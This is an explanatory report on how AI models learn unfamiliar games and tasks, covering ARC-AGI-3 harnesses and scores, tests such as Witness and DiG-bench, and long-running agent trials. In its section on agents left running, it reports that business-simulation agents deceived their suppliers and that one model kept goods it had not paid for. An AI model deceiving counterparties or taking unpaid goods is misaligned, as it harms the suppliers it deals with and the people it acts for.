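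A common interface makes models easier to compare, but it doesn't affect them all equally. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately and to use that reasoning later. Removing the earlier reasoning puts them in an unfamiliar situation, somewhat like a person who has to play with no memory except a notebook. That person might learn to take excellent notes, but the test would then measure note-taking as well as learning.

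Chollet accepted part of this argument in July. According to The Decoder, he considered general-purpose settings fair if nobody had developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and all users of the interface could use them. He acknowledged that different settings for different providers could create "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if the settings and costs were reported clearly.

The ranking depends on the harness. Under the Standard harness, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points and Gemini 4 Argon by 31. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra is first, and all three models are probably within three points of one another. The Standard harness therefore still separates the leading models, but largely by how well they cope with forgetting.

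The Provider Adapter is the better test of whether models can learn an unfamiliar task in context, because a model can't learn from information the harness has removed. The Standard scores still matter because any task that runs long enough exceeds the context, and the model then has to decide what to keep in notes or a summary. Astra also used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter across the 167 combinations of game and effort that it solved with both harnesses.

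### Fewer moves than people, at a higher price

*ARC-AGI-3* had said in advance that an AI system would beat the benchmark when it matched human action efficiency on private games it was seeing for the first time. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra, run with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer moves per level. On a level where the median successful player took 30 moves, Astra would typically take about 14 or 15. The score is capped just above the human baseline, so it doesn't reflect much of this advantage.

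The baseline leaves out people who failed a level, so Astra did better than the typical successful player and far better than the typical tester. Even its 62.7% with the Standard harness is probably above the average person's score, which can't exceed about 60% on the public games and is presumably lower on the harder hidden ones.

The comparison counts moves, not thinking time. Human testers had a time limit and a bonus for each game, which gave them a reason to play quickly but not to save moves, so it was sensible for them to press a few extra buttons to see what happened. Still, each move gives the player experience of the game, and Astra needed less of that experience than people did. The move count doesn't measure how much experience Astra had beforehand, including any practice on similar games.

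The Foundation also noticed that once leading models understood how a game worked, they usually solved it about as efficiently as people. Brute-force methods, by contrast, may finish a game but take far more moves. Low scores in the early months therefore came largely from games that models never understood, rather than from slow progress through games they did.

People were much cheaper than Astra. Astra's best-scoring run cost about $340 per game with the Provider Adapter and about $475 with the Standard harness, while the Foundation paid its testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. But people completed only 42% of their attempts on the public games, so each completed game cost about $30 in session fees plus the $5 bonus. By that measure, Astra with the Provider Adapter cost about ten times as much as a person, though Astra's games were harder.

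Because most of a tester's fee pays for their time and willingness to come, the Foundation also priced the brain's energy as electricity, which came to less than a tenth of a cent per game. This more extreme comparison is a poor guide to what either learner costs to use, and it leaves out OpenAI's training runs and the tester's upbringing.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra's cost per game fell steadily as reasoning increased, from $426 at "none" to $315 at "max". This is presumably because a model that thinks first needs fewer moves, and each extra move means processing the context again. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5, an earlier model, scored only 0.43% even though its run cost around $10,000, or about $180 per game.

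### Astra's notes

Astra's notes from the games show what it had learned. ARC Prize reproduces several from s5i5, a game with colored mechanisms that the player can lengthen, shorten and rotate. One reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which is a plan for three changes, in order, to the mechanisms whose colors are numbered 8 and 10. Another note lists the screen coordinates of the control for each operation. In the game wa30, Astra recorded the turn, the character's position, the direction it was facing and whether it was carrying anything.

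Astra invented its own shorthand for each game and used it to record objects, rules and unfinished plans. Other models had done something similar, including Opus 5, which wrote equations for reflections, but the Foundation found Astra's notes more precise and compact. The notes also contained rules that a model could plan with, which were missing in May. Opus 4.7 had identified that a key turned the bucket but never wrote down a rule it could use for planning, and GPT-5.5 had described many possible games without settling on one. A model can check a rule such as "this control shortens that arm" against the next board and combine it with other rules.

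The notes are weaker evidence about why Astra succeeded. Astra scored far higher when it didn't have to depend on them, and a model can write a neat rule that is false. The games also suit this kind of algebra unusually well because they are deterministic and have a few exact operations.

### A complete record and a way to search it

When compaction summarizes earlier moves, it may leave out a detail whose importance becomes clear only 200 moves later. At Duke University, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried the opposite approach in *PRO-LONG*. Their harness records every move in a text file, including its number, the level, the model's plan, the action and the resulting board. The model works as a coding agent, so it can search this file or write a program to analyze it without loading the whole history into its context. For example, it might look up every move that changed the score.

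In s5i5, Claude Fable 5 wrote a small simulator of the game and tested it against the log of its earlier moves. It replayed those moves through the simulator, compared the predicted boards with the real ones, found a mismatch and corrected a rule. This took computing time but no further moves in the game.

Fox and colleagues tested the same coding agents with and without the log. On the 25 public games, the log raised the scores of three models by an average of 18 percentage points. Tools for writing notes added little once the agents had the complete log. The log helped most in games where the current board doesn't show how the game works. In g50t, for example, the player can rewind and leave behind a "ghost" that repeats the earlier path, so the player has to remember that path.

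GPT-5.5 scored 41.2% with this harness and up to 500 moves per game, compared with 0.43% in the official test. The official test used the semi-private games, but the difference between the two sets is much too small to explain the gap. The log explains only part of the gap, since it added between 15.7 and 21 points for each model. Without it, GPT-5.5 must have scored between 20% and 26% using only code, its own files and a context of about 250,000 tokens. The model seemed almost unable to learn these games in May, but it could learn a fair share of them with better tools, although some of that improvement comes from letting programs do work that people did in their heads.

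Claude Fable 5 reached 97.4% with PRO-LONG when the researchers allowed it more moves and counted the better of two runs for each game. Elaborate instructions seem to matter little. The PRO-LONG prompt is about 30 lines. A rival harness with a prompt of around 600 lines scored only four points more with GPT-5.5 and used 5.8 times as many tokens. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* likewise attributes its result to a minimal harness that developers already use for other work.

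The Foundation also ran Astra with PRO-LONG. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find a path. It added a second program when it needed to fight, a third for moving patrols, and a script to check its predictions against what had happened. The Foundation treats this as the combined performance of a model and its tools, because the human testers could not run code or take notes.

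### The offline competition

Entries to the Foundation's contest had to run without internet access, so teams couldn't use the leading commercial models. The entries played the 55 fully private games, which no commercial model has attempted. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, ahead of Fields Model, the winner of the ARC-AGI-2 contest. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed. Fox and colleagues won the prize for papers.

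Tufa Labs had also led at the end of June, with an entry called The Duck, which ARC Prize described when it awarded the first milestone prize. The Duck ran Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and let it play by writing and running Python. The model could view the board as an image or as text, or zoom in on part of it. When the context filled up, The Duck deleted the oldest messages, as the official harness did. Tufa Labs found that tools made by hand for the games hurt performance, and credited its gains to better models and to using images.

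The second- and third-placed entries in June both had Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion weights, choose moves directly from pictures of the board, and both added a regularly updated memory. The second also had rules about where to click, such as favoring small, button-like shapes in rare colors. The third could also propose and compare several moves, but its best run had this feature turned off. Its developer warned that results on the public games did not reliably predict scores on the hidden ones.

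The winning score of 72.56% shows that open models can learn many of these games on modest hardware. It isn't directly comparable with commercial models' scores, because the games differ and a contest team can design its software for this one test. The best contest agents combine what a model learned in context with what their developers learned about ARC-AGI-3 over about seven months.

### The Foundation's own limits

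The Foundation called Astra's result a major milestone and meaningful progress towards generalization, but said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. It had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. ARC Prize points out that the games have a narrow format, the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a fixed goal. Real work often has none of these features. A customer may react differently to the same message on two days, and a manager may change the goal halfway through.

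The Foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-4, will move away from learning how an existing system works. According to Faisal, the Foundation plans to release it in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of applying known ones. In September, the Foundation was also considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems.

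## Whether the gains carry over to other unfamiliar tasks

GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 may mean that the model has become better at learning unfamiliar games, or that OpenAI trained it on so many similar games that it had little left to learn. Only a better learner would also do well on tasks that look nothing like those games.

Practice on lookalike tasks is easy to arrange because a model can invent and solve the tasks itself, then train on the reasoning that worked, as *ARC-AGI-3* describes. The model memorizes answers less than it learns a routine of looking for objects, comparing them across examples and trying a rule about contact. Suppose the designers of a test draw on 50 game mechanics and combine three in each game. There are 19,600 possible combinations, so a million invented games would cover each one about 51 times on average. A private game built from the same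 50 mechanics would then be new mainly in its layout, but the model would still have to learn any mechanic outside those 50.

If practice explains the scores, they should stay high on new games in ARC's format. When the format or the kind of rule changes, scores should drop and newer models should lose most of their lead over older ones. If newer models are better at adapting, they should keep their lead in formats that nobody trained them on. The two explanations can both be partly true. In the experiments on small networks, practice on enough different functions produced a method that also worked on new functions, so training a model on thousands of kinds of games may improve its ability to learn as well as prepare it for similar games.

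### Signs of prior exposure

The best-known evidence of exposure comes from the ARC grid puzzles. The Foundation sends each puzzle to a model as a grid of digits, without mentioning ARC or any colors. While solving one, Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote of a "Magenta Square on Green", taking 6 as magenta and 3 as green, which are the colors ARC uses to display those digits to people. These colors can't be inferred from the digits, so the model almost certainly learned them in training.

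Chollet and colleagues can't tell whether the exposure was deliberate or how much it helped. A model could also learn the color code from web pages about the puzzles, without training on any invented ones. The remark is therefore good evidence that Gemini 3's training data included information about the test, but much weaker evidence that Google trained the model on similar invented puzzles.

Training dates suggest that practice on the games may have raised some models' ARC-AGI-3 scores. Among the models whose training cutoffs *Schema* lists, none with a cutoff before the games' release in March 2026 scored above about 20% without extra tools. Claude Opus 5, whose training data ends in May, and GPT-6 Astra, whose data ends in April, scored well above that. But newer models tend to be better at most things, so the dates alone don't show that practice caused the higher scores.

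Older models also did very well with better tools. In the Schema harness, a model writes its theory of a game as a program, checks the program against every past move, and uses it to search for a plan. With this harness, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the public games and used 57% as many moves as the human baseline. Because its training data end in January 2026, it can't have learned these games from published copies, apart from the few preview games. But the harness's developers could study the public games, so some of the credit may belong to them.

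The Foundation tested this kind of preparation, in which people do part of the adapting, using a harness from Duke University. Researchers had built harnesses for three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, without access to the other public games, and the Foundation then tried them on the full public set. With Claude Opus 4.6, the Duke harness raised the score to 97.1% on a variant of tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35.

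The Foundation concluded that the benefits of such engineering don't carry over to unseen games. But tr87 isn't among the three games it names as the researchers' targets, so the benefits seem to have carried over in the 97.1% result. The failure on bp35 is also weak evidence for the conclusion, since few human testers finished that game. The two results show that a harness can help enormously with one game and not at all with another, but they don't show that the difference depends on whether its developers had seen the game.

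Models have so far done about as well on new games in the same format. For *Continual-ARC* (2026), agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 28 games for ARC's game engine, designed to differ from the 25 public ones. Opus 5.5 solved all 112 levels it played. Kimi, a weaker model, solved 27% of the levels in the 25 new games that the researchers kept and 33% in the public games, a difference small enough to be chance. Models therefore don't depend on having seen particular games. But several of the new games are versions of well-known puzzles, so practice on similar puzzles would also prepare a model for them.

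### Witness

A change of format is more informative. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles inspired by a 2016 video game of the same name. The player draws a path across a grid from a start to a goal and submits it. The game rejects any path that breaks a hidden rule and highlights the cells where the path broke it. A simple rule might require the path to pass through every marked dot.

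The test set consists of 17 private games with 20 levels each. A program generated the rules and discarded levels that random play could solve. The first four levels of each game introduce its rules, the fifth tests them, and the later ones mostly require planning longer paths. Models received the board as text, along with their own notes and a record of recent attempts, but couldn't run code. Scoring uses the ARC-AGI-3 formula, and members of the research team who didn't know the rules set the human pace.

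The table compares three models on both tests, in percent.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 1.5 | 30.2 | 62.7 |
| Witness, first five levels | 22.8 | 30.6 | 27.6 |
| Witness, all 20 levels | 1.8 | 9.4 | 11.3 |
| Witness, first five levels, raw grid instead of text | 11.0 | 30.3 | – |
| Witness, first five levels, minimal harness | 3.3 | 11.3 | – |

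On ARC-AGI-3, Opus 5 scored 20 times as high as Opus 4.8, and Astra scored twice as high as Opus 5. But on the first five levels of Witness, Opus 5 was only a third better than Opus 4.8, and Astra was no better than Opus 5. Practice on ARC-like games would produce this pattern.

Part of Opus 5's jump on ARC-AGI-3 probably comes from reading grids better, though. When the researchers replaced the text board with a raw grid of numbers, which is closer to what models see in ARC-AGI-3, Opus 4.8 lost half its score, while Opus 5 lost almost nothing. Opus 5 was also limited to 16,000 reasoning tokens per reply, while Opus 4.8 ran at its maximum effort, so the comparison may understate the newer model's gain.

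In absolute terms, all the models did badly. Fable 5 had the highest score on the first five levels, 36.4%, and completed 24% of all levels. A run ends when a model fails a level, so most of the other 76% are levels it never reached. People have completed every level, but the researchers didn't measure how well an ordinary person would do.

To find out why models fail, Ning and colleagues tested them with and without a description of the rules. The models played the first five levels of eight easier public games, without extended reasoning. With general advice on how to experiment, Opus 5 scored 63.6% and Astra 68.8%. With a plain description of the rules, they scored 97.8% and 98.6% and completed every level in all 40 runs. Since both models could apply the rules almost perfectly, their lower scores without the description are direct evidence that leading models of mid-2026 still had trouble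 learning some unfamiliar rules from experience when they answered without extended reasoning.

In July, The Decoder reported on earlier Witness tests by Guanghan Ning. In a game built on common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making any moves, so it could not have learned them from playing. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thought these results were consistent with training on data from the same genre, though the test can't show what data Anthropic used.

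Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation replied that the conventional game may not test novelty and that the other result may be an isolated failure. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, even though it scored far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness, but much less than on ARC-AGI-3. One game is too little evidence to show that a model has trouble with unusual combinations. The remark before the first move is more informative, because it shows that a model can do well on a supposedly unfamiliar game by recognizing it.

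### What practice teaches

Developers of commercial models rarely reveal what their models practice on, but Ning and colleagues openly measured the effect of practice on a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B. They trained it on 22 games that used the same engine as the test but had different rules. In each of 30 rounds, the model played every game eight times, and the researchers rewarded it mainly for the number of levels it solved.

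On the private games, its score for the first five levels rose from 2.1% to 5.4%, and it solved 122 of 1,700 levels, up from 67. It also gained an average of 4.1 percentage points on four outside tests, which involved decoding ciphers, finding physical laws, choosing informative experiments and trying to disprove one's own hypothesis. So practice on one kind of puzzle carried over to quite different tasks, but the effect was small. An even smaller model, with 9 billion weights, didn't improve.

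The researchers also gave this model the rules of the eight public games. Before training, the rules barely helped, and it scored 10.1% with them and 9.1% with only general advice. After ten rounds of practice, it scored 47.7% with the rules and 20.2% with general advice. Much of what it had learned was how to play this type of game once it knew the rules, and it improved less at discovering them. If practice works similarly in larger models, it could greatly raise their scores on ARC-like games while making them only slightly better at finding the rules of other tasks.

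### Strings, mazes and a board game

Other tests suggest broader gains. Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) wrote the 70 games in *DiG-bench* by hand. Each game's world is a short string of characters. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, the player has to discover that standing on a certain symbol triples the length of a bridge. The rules and the goal are hidden, and many games have a mode for safe experiments. Efficiency doesn't count toward the score.

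Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, and GPT-5.5, released three months earlier, won about 18. That is a large improvement in a format with no grids or colors, although the gap between the two models was far larger on ARC-AGI-3. Each game was solved by at least one person on a first attempt, but many of the players were puzzle enthusiasts and some played for over an hour, so this is weak evidence of how the average person would do.

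Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro the rules raised its wins from 18 to 69, which again suggests that the main obstacle is discovering them. But Battleday and colleagues also rewrote five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games as text, and the same model completed every level in about as many steps as people. Its official ARC-AGI-3 score was 0.4%. According to *Schema*, its training data end in January 2025, before the Foundation had released even the preview games. At least for these five games, the model could already learn the rules, and its low official score came from how the games were presented.

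*Schema* tested GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public DiG-bench games. In a basic harness, Astra won 11 games at medium effort, 16 at high and 19 at maximum. With the Schema harness, it won 19, 20 and 21. Astra's training data end four months before the games came out, so it had not been trained on them. Battleday and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro won public and private games at similar rates, so the public ones are probably not unusually easy. These results are some of the best evidence that the improvement extends beyond ARC.

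Even if a test's examples are unpublished, a model may have practiced on similar kinds of games. Battleday and colleagues speculate that developers now train models in so many artificial environments that many short games fall between ones a model has already played.

*Schema* also includes a much longer test, MazeBench, a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms with 100 gems and unexplained machinery. With the Schema harness, Astra collected 33 gems and visited 139 rooms in 27,819 moves. The 50 best human players collected a median of 29 gems, visited a median of about 137 rooms, and averaged 65,876 moves. With OpenAI's ordinary coding harness, Codex, Astra had collected 23 gems after 20,673 moves, compared with 30 for the Schema run at the same point. In one room, Astra worked out that the player slides on ice until something stops it. About 25,000 moves later, it used the rule to plan a 38-move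 route through a new ice maze. By then the harness had summarized the context at least 20 times, but the rule remained in the program. The results come from very few runs and measure the combined performance of the model and its harness.

According to the same paper, the strongest models did worse than people on AutumnBench, Archana Warrier and colleagues' 2025 test of learning in unfamiliar environments. That result predates the large gains of 2026.

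Commercial games can also be unfamiliar if few people write about them. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* uses an obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. The rulebook is available, so the player has to learn strategy rather than hidden rules. A model plays the first five days of the campaign ten times, taking notes. Its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of its last two attempts. Thirteen people with varying experience completed a similar test.

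In July 2026, models hardly improved with practice. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI has found that leading models score above the median person on average and occasionally match the best. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models reached two or three more.

Astra's first results were so high partly because it found a card that let it bypass the game's limits on fatigue and travel. Earlier models had played the card without fully exploiting it, and the best human player had found the same trick. Epoch AI banned the card to measure broader skill, which makes the test more useful. But discovering the trick was itself a success at learning an unfamiliar game, and that success seems unlikely to have come from practice on ARC-like grids.

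### Right answers by other routes

A model can pass a test of rule learning without finding the intended rule. In May, Opus 4.7 completed the first level of an ARC-AGI-3 game with a wrong theory of how clicking worked. One remedy is to test the same concept in many versions, as ConceptARC does with concepts from the grid puzzles. A learner that has the concept should recognize it in every version, while one that relies on a superficial feature should fail when that feature is missing.

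Ning and colleagues examined how models had won. When they ran Witness with Prime Agent, a harness that lets models write and run code, Opus 5's score on the first five levels rose from 30.6% to 68.1%. The score fell to 55.3% after they discarded wins in which the model had taken no part or a single piece of code had submitted at least three wrong paths. It fell to 4.4% when they counted only wins in which the model had chosen the moves without a solver.

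The last figure understates the model's understanding. A program that searches for valid paths may contain a rule that the model discovered, and once the researchers disqualified one level, they also discarded all later ones. But the audit shows that a high score with tools can include a fair amount of automated trial and error, which would not work when each attempt is slow or expensive.

### New mathematics

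People sometimes take the mathematical results of 2026 as proof that AI can handle anything new. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks. The conjecture is that any network that stays connected when any one link is removed has a collection of loops that together use every link exactly twice. GPT-6 Astra has since helped solve other longstanding problems and scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, according to OpenAI.

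A model can't recall a proof that nobody has written, so these results refute the idea that models only retrieve what they have seen. A long proof also requires a model to build on statements it established a few pages earlier, which is in-context learning in the broad sense.

These mathematical results are much weaker evidence that a model can learn quickly in an unfamiliar field. Mathematicians have published an enormous amount about networks, including failed approaches to famous conjectures, and a model absorbs much of this in training. It can also check its steps exactly and try many approaches before one succeeds. By Chollet's definition, a solver that starts with so much knowledge gets less credit for what it achieves, so an impressive proof doesn't show that the model learns efficiently.

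GPT-5.6 Sol proved the conjecture but did badly on ARC-AGI-3, so success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. Even with better memory settings, it scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester on the public games. Its success in mathematics fits the view of Chollet and colleagues that models do well where they have broad knowledge and a reliable way to check their answers, but it doesn't show how models do without these.

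### Telling the explanations apart

Practice on particular games can't explain all the gains. Astra did well on text games that came out after its training data ended, and it found a trick in an obscure board game that earlier models had missed. But the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores overstates how much models have improved at learning, because it also reflects better reading of grids, better memory and probably some practice. On Witness, Astra's lead over Opus 5 disappeared on the levels that teach the rules, and both models did far better when someone told them the rules.

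The cleanest experiment would be to train two copies of a leading model identically, except for leaving all ARC-like puzzles and games out of one copy's training. If that copy scored almost as well on ARC-AGI-3, practice on similar tasks would matter little. Only the developers can run this experiment, and none has published one. The Witness training run is a smaller experiment that added the games instead of removing them.

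New formats can help outsiders tell whether models are adapting better or have just had more practice. They would need to test older and newer models in the same harness, with and without the rules, and compare them with ordinary people on a first attempt. If models are adapting better, being told the rules should help each generation less than the last, even in formats that appeared after its training ended. If practice explains the gains, scores on every new format should start low and rise only once developers have had time to train on it.

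The evidence so far is mixed. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 started below 1% and rose within six months, as the practice explanation predicts, though the harness lowered the early scores. On DiG-bench, Astra won 19 of 21 games without any such delay. ARC-AGI-4 will be another test, and the most informative scores will come from models whose training ended before its release.

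## Learning over days and weeks in deployed agents

New employees are usually slow in their first week and much faster after six months, when they know the customers, the files and their colleagues' habits. Tests that last a few hours can't show whether an AI agent improves at a job in this way. Many longer trials measure how long an agent can keep working, but an agent can work for weeks without getting any better.

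### What familiarity is worth

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, includes a small comparison of people who know a job with people who don't. The researchers timed the maintainers of one of METR's own code repositories and skilled outside contractors on four real issues from that repository.

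| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 1 |
| Change a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 |
| One half of a two-part issue | 5 min | 69 min | 1 |
| Write comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 |

The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Three models from 2024 tried the same issues, and their success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. In about 30 attempts, no model fully solved the issue about comments. The contractors often didn't know the project's tools, while the models knew them but had trouble with the wider context of the codebase.

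Four pairs of times are very little evidence. Three of the issues took a maintainer only five minutes, so the time a contractor spent reading the instructions could inflate the ratio a lot. The comparison suggests that familiarity with a repository helps people a great deal, but it can't show whether a model would gain as much, because every model started without any experience of the repository.

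METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, rates tasks by how long they take people. METR still distinguishes newcomers from maintainers, advising readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer, but it gives no new times for maintainers.

METR also found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower in early 2025. It ran a second experiment to update that figure, but in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) judged the new data unreliable. More and more developers had declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and their absence probably made the tools look less useful than they were.

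### Agents left running

The longest unattended run with a published length was on a programming test. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that a model spent 19 days and $2,600 on one attempt to rebuild an existing program without its source code. The run is good evidence of the model's endurance but provides little evidence about whether it improved, because it worked on a single task and nobody compared its later work with its earlier work.

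Running a business gives an agent more chances to learn because the same decisions recur. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine, and has one simulated year to make money. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports average final balances of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra, $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $11,182 for Claude Opus 5. The newer Opus 5.5 ended with $9,235, though the difference from Opus 5 is within the margin of about $2,100 reported for Opus 5.

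A model that knew how to run a vending machine from the first day would make a large profit over the year without learning anything. Profit also depends on how a model behaves. Andon Labs found that all three models it tested in September deceived their suppliers, and that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for.

*AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu et al., 2026) followed profits through a similar simulated year. The model Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro finished the year $495 ahead, but its running profit averaged −$10 because it recovered late. The recovery might reflect learning, although the agent could see only the current state of the business and summaries of at most eight recent steps. Another model, Hy3 Preview, made an average profit of $1,555 in a harder version of the test, even though four of its five runs ended early after 20 days without a successful order.

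Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real businesses. It gave an agent called Mona a lease, a budget and full authority over a café in Stockholm, and PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covered the first two weeks. Its San Francisco shop fared worse. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which summarizes a local newspaper's visit in September, says the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. The Slashdot piece also mentions an AI-run vending machine that went bankrupt after reporters talked the agent into giving away its stock.

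These cases are at best anecdotes about learning. Curious visitors may fill an AI-run café for two weeks, and a bad location can ruin a shop no matter who manages it. To find out whether experience helped, Andon Labs would need to have a second copy of the agent take over the same shop with no memory of it.

### The same agent with and without its past

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison by running each system twice on a sequence of related problems, once with its history and once with a fresh start on every problem. The problems cover six kinds of work, including forecasting sales, maintaining software and querying a database. This test is different from the CL-bench of Tencent and Fudan University.

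In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. An agent that remembers this needs fewer queries later. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement each system achieved:

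gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context, had an average gain of 25.4%. An agent would have about the same gain if it scored 0.40 with fresh starts and 0.55 with its history, out of a maximum of 1 (0.15 / 0.60 = 25%). The model clearly learned to forecast sales and to map radio channels, but gained almost nothing in software, poker or the study of disease outbreaks. Because gain is measured against the maximum score, it doesn't show how far the model was behind a person.

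Cheng and colleagues used the same kind of control for puzzles in which a model asks questions to uncover a hidden story. They compared attempts made after six other solved puzzles with attempts made without them. Only one of the five models, Qwen 3.6 Plus, clearly benefited from the earlier puzzles, gaining 12.6 points out of 100.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) resembles office work more closely but lacks this control. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 series of five assignments, with later assignments building on earlier ones. In one series, an agent compares two versions of a processor design, diagnoses a bug, adapts a fix, checks the chip's security and writes a notice to customers. The agents kept their notes and skills from one series to the next.

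The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's coding harness Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the series, even with feedback and a second try. These low figures alone don't measure learning, because failing one assignment ends the series, and the agent must meet all of an assignment's roughly 27 criteria to pass. The test's creators acknowledge that isolating the effect of remembered experience would take another run with the agent's memory reset before each series.

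Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared agents with college students in *Learn2Play Bench*, using 20 text games they wrote with odd hidden rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and working hard doesn't. Both groups played each game five or ten times. The "learning gain" in the table is the average score in the last two or three attempts minus the average in the first two or three.

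| Player | Best score | Average score | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Five best students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |

The leading agents improved at least as much as the best of the 21 to 30 students who played each game. The students still reached the highest scores, apparently because they varied their strategies more. Agents often settled for a strategy that partly worked.

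In half the games, the characters or layout changed between attempts while the rules stayed the same. Li and colleagues compared these with versions where nothing changed. The changes slowed Opus 5's improvement slightly, from 4.1 to 3.5 points per attempt, but cut Claude Sonnet 5's from 4.9 to 2.2. In a game about pleasing a boss, Opus 5 applied what it had learned from earlier bosses, whereas Sonnet 5 tested each new boss from scratch.

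### Context, notes and logs

All these agents had fixed weights, so they could learn only through the context. The simplest method is to keep the whole history in the context. In June 2026, Patel asked in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* whether an employee's first six months might eventually fit into a context window.

That would take a very large context window. An agent that reads and writes a million new tokens each working day would accumulate about 125 million in six months, over a hundred times what a million-token window can hold. Even if the full history fit, the model might not use it well. Asawa and colleagues found that models relied too heavily on recent problems and kept early mistaken beliefs despite feedback that their answers were wrong.

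Most agents therefore store something shorter. They may keep written notes, or search a record of past events for the few that seem relevant. The table shows the gains, in percent, of two models in *Continual Learning Bench* with different kinds of memory.

| Memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context | 25.4 | 20.1 |
| Developer's coding harness, which summarizes older history | 23.9 | 14.6 |
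| The model's own notes | 18.2 | 7.8 |
| Ten most relevant stored memories (Mem0) | – | 20.2 |
| Playbook revised after each problem (ACE) | – | 8.6 |

Asawa and colleagues concluded that keeping the plain history in context works better than using systems designed to manage memory. This holds for systems that keep notes or playbooks, but GPT-5.4 gained as much from searching stored memories with Mem0 as from its full history. The sequences also had at most 90 problems, so most of the history could fit in the context. Plain history has less of an advantage once it no longer fits.

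Notes fail when the model writes down a conclusion that its evidence doesn't support. In one of Li's games, the player combines ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, a program that revised the agent's instructions added an instruction to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. A raw log would have recorded only the failure, and the agent could have reconsidered what it meant. With the model Kimi K3, raw logs beat every method that turned experience into lessons, but with Opus 5, two such methods outscored the logs.

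A note may also record what worked without recording how. Cheng and colleagues gave models a solved computing problem and then a similar one with new inputs. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of the new problems after seeing the answer, an explanation and the code for the solved one, but only 6% after seeing the answer alone. An agent that records only what worked may have to discover the method again.

Searchable logs preserve the details, as they did for agents playing ARC-AGI-3, but the agent has to know when to search and what to search for. A clerk's note from March about a customer's unusual contract is useless in September if nothing prompts the agent to look for it. The most successful agents in Li's games could decide when to review earlier feedback, run calculations or check a plan. With the same Opus 5 model, the general coding harness OpenCode scored 74.5 at best, compared with 66.1 for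 the best method that wrote lessons and 60.9 for supplying raw logs automatically.

### Training on experience

The alternative is to put experience into the weights, where it takes up no space in the context. A system can do this by writing its own training data, the approach of SEAL, a 2025 method for self-adapting language models. Suppose an agent has found out that the review database stores electronics prices in cents:

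1. The model turns the discovery into training examples. One might ask what a price of 1999 means for a phone, with the answer $19.99. Others rephrase the fact or spell out what follows from it.
2. A copy of the model takes gradient steps on these examples.
3. The copy answers new questions about the database with nothing about cents in its context.
4. If the copy does better than the original, the system rewards the model for writing examples of that kind, so its next examples should be more useful.

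The first step matters because Lampinen's group found that models fine-tuned on bare facts often miss simple consequences of those facts. The third step requires questions with known answers, which a company may not have for most of what an employee learns.

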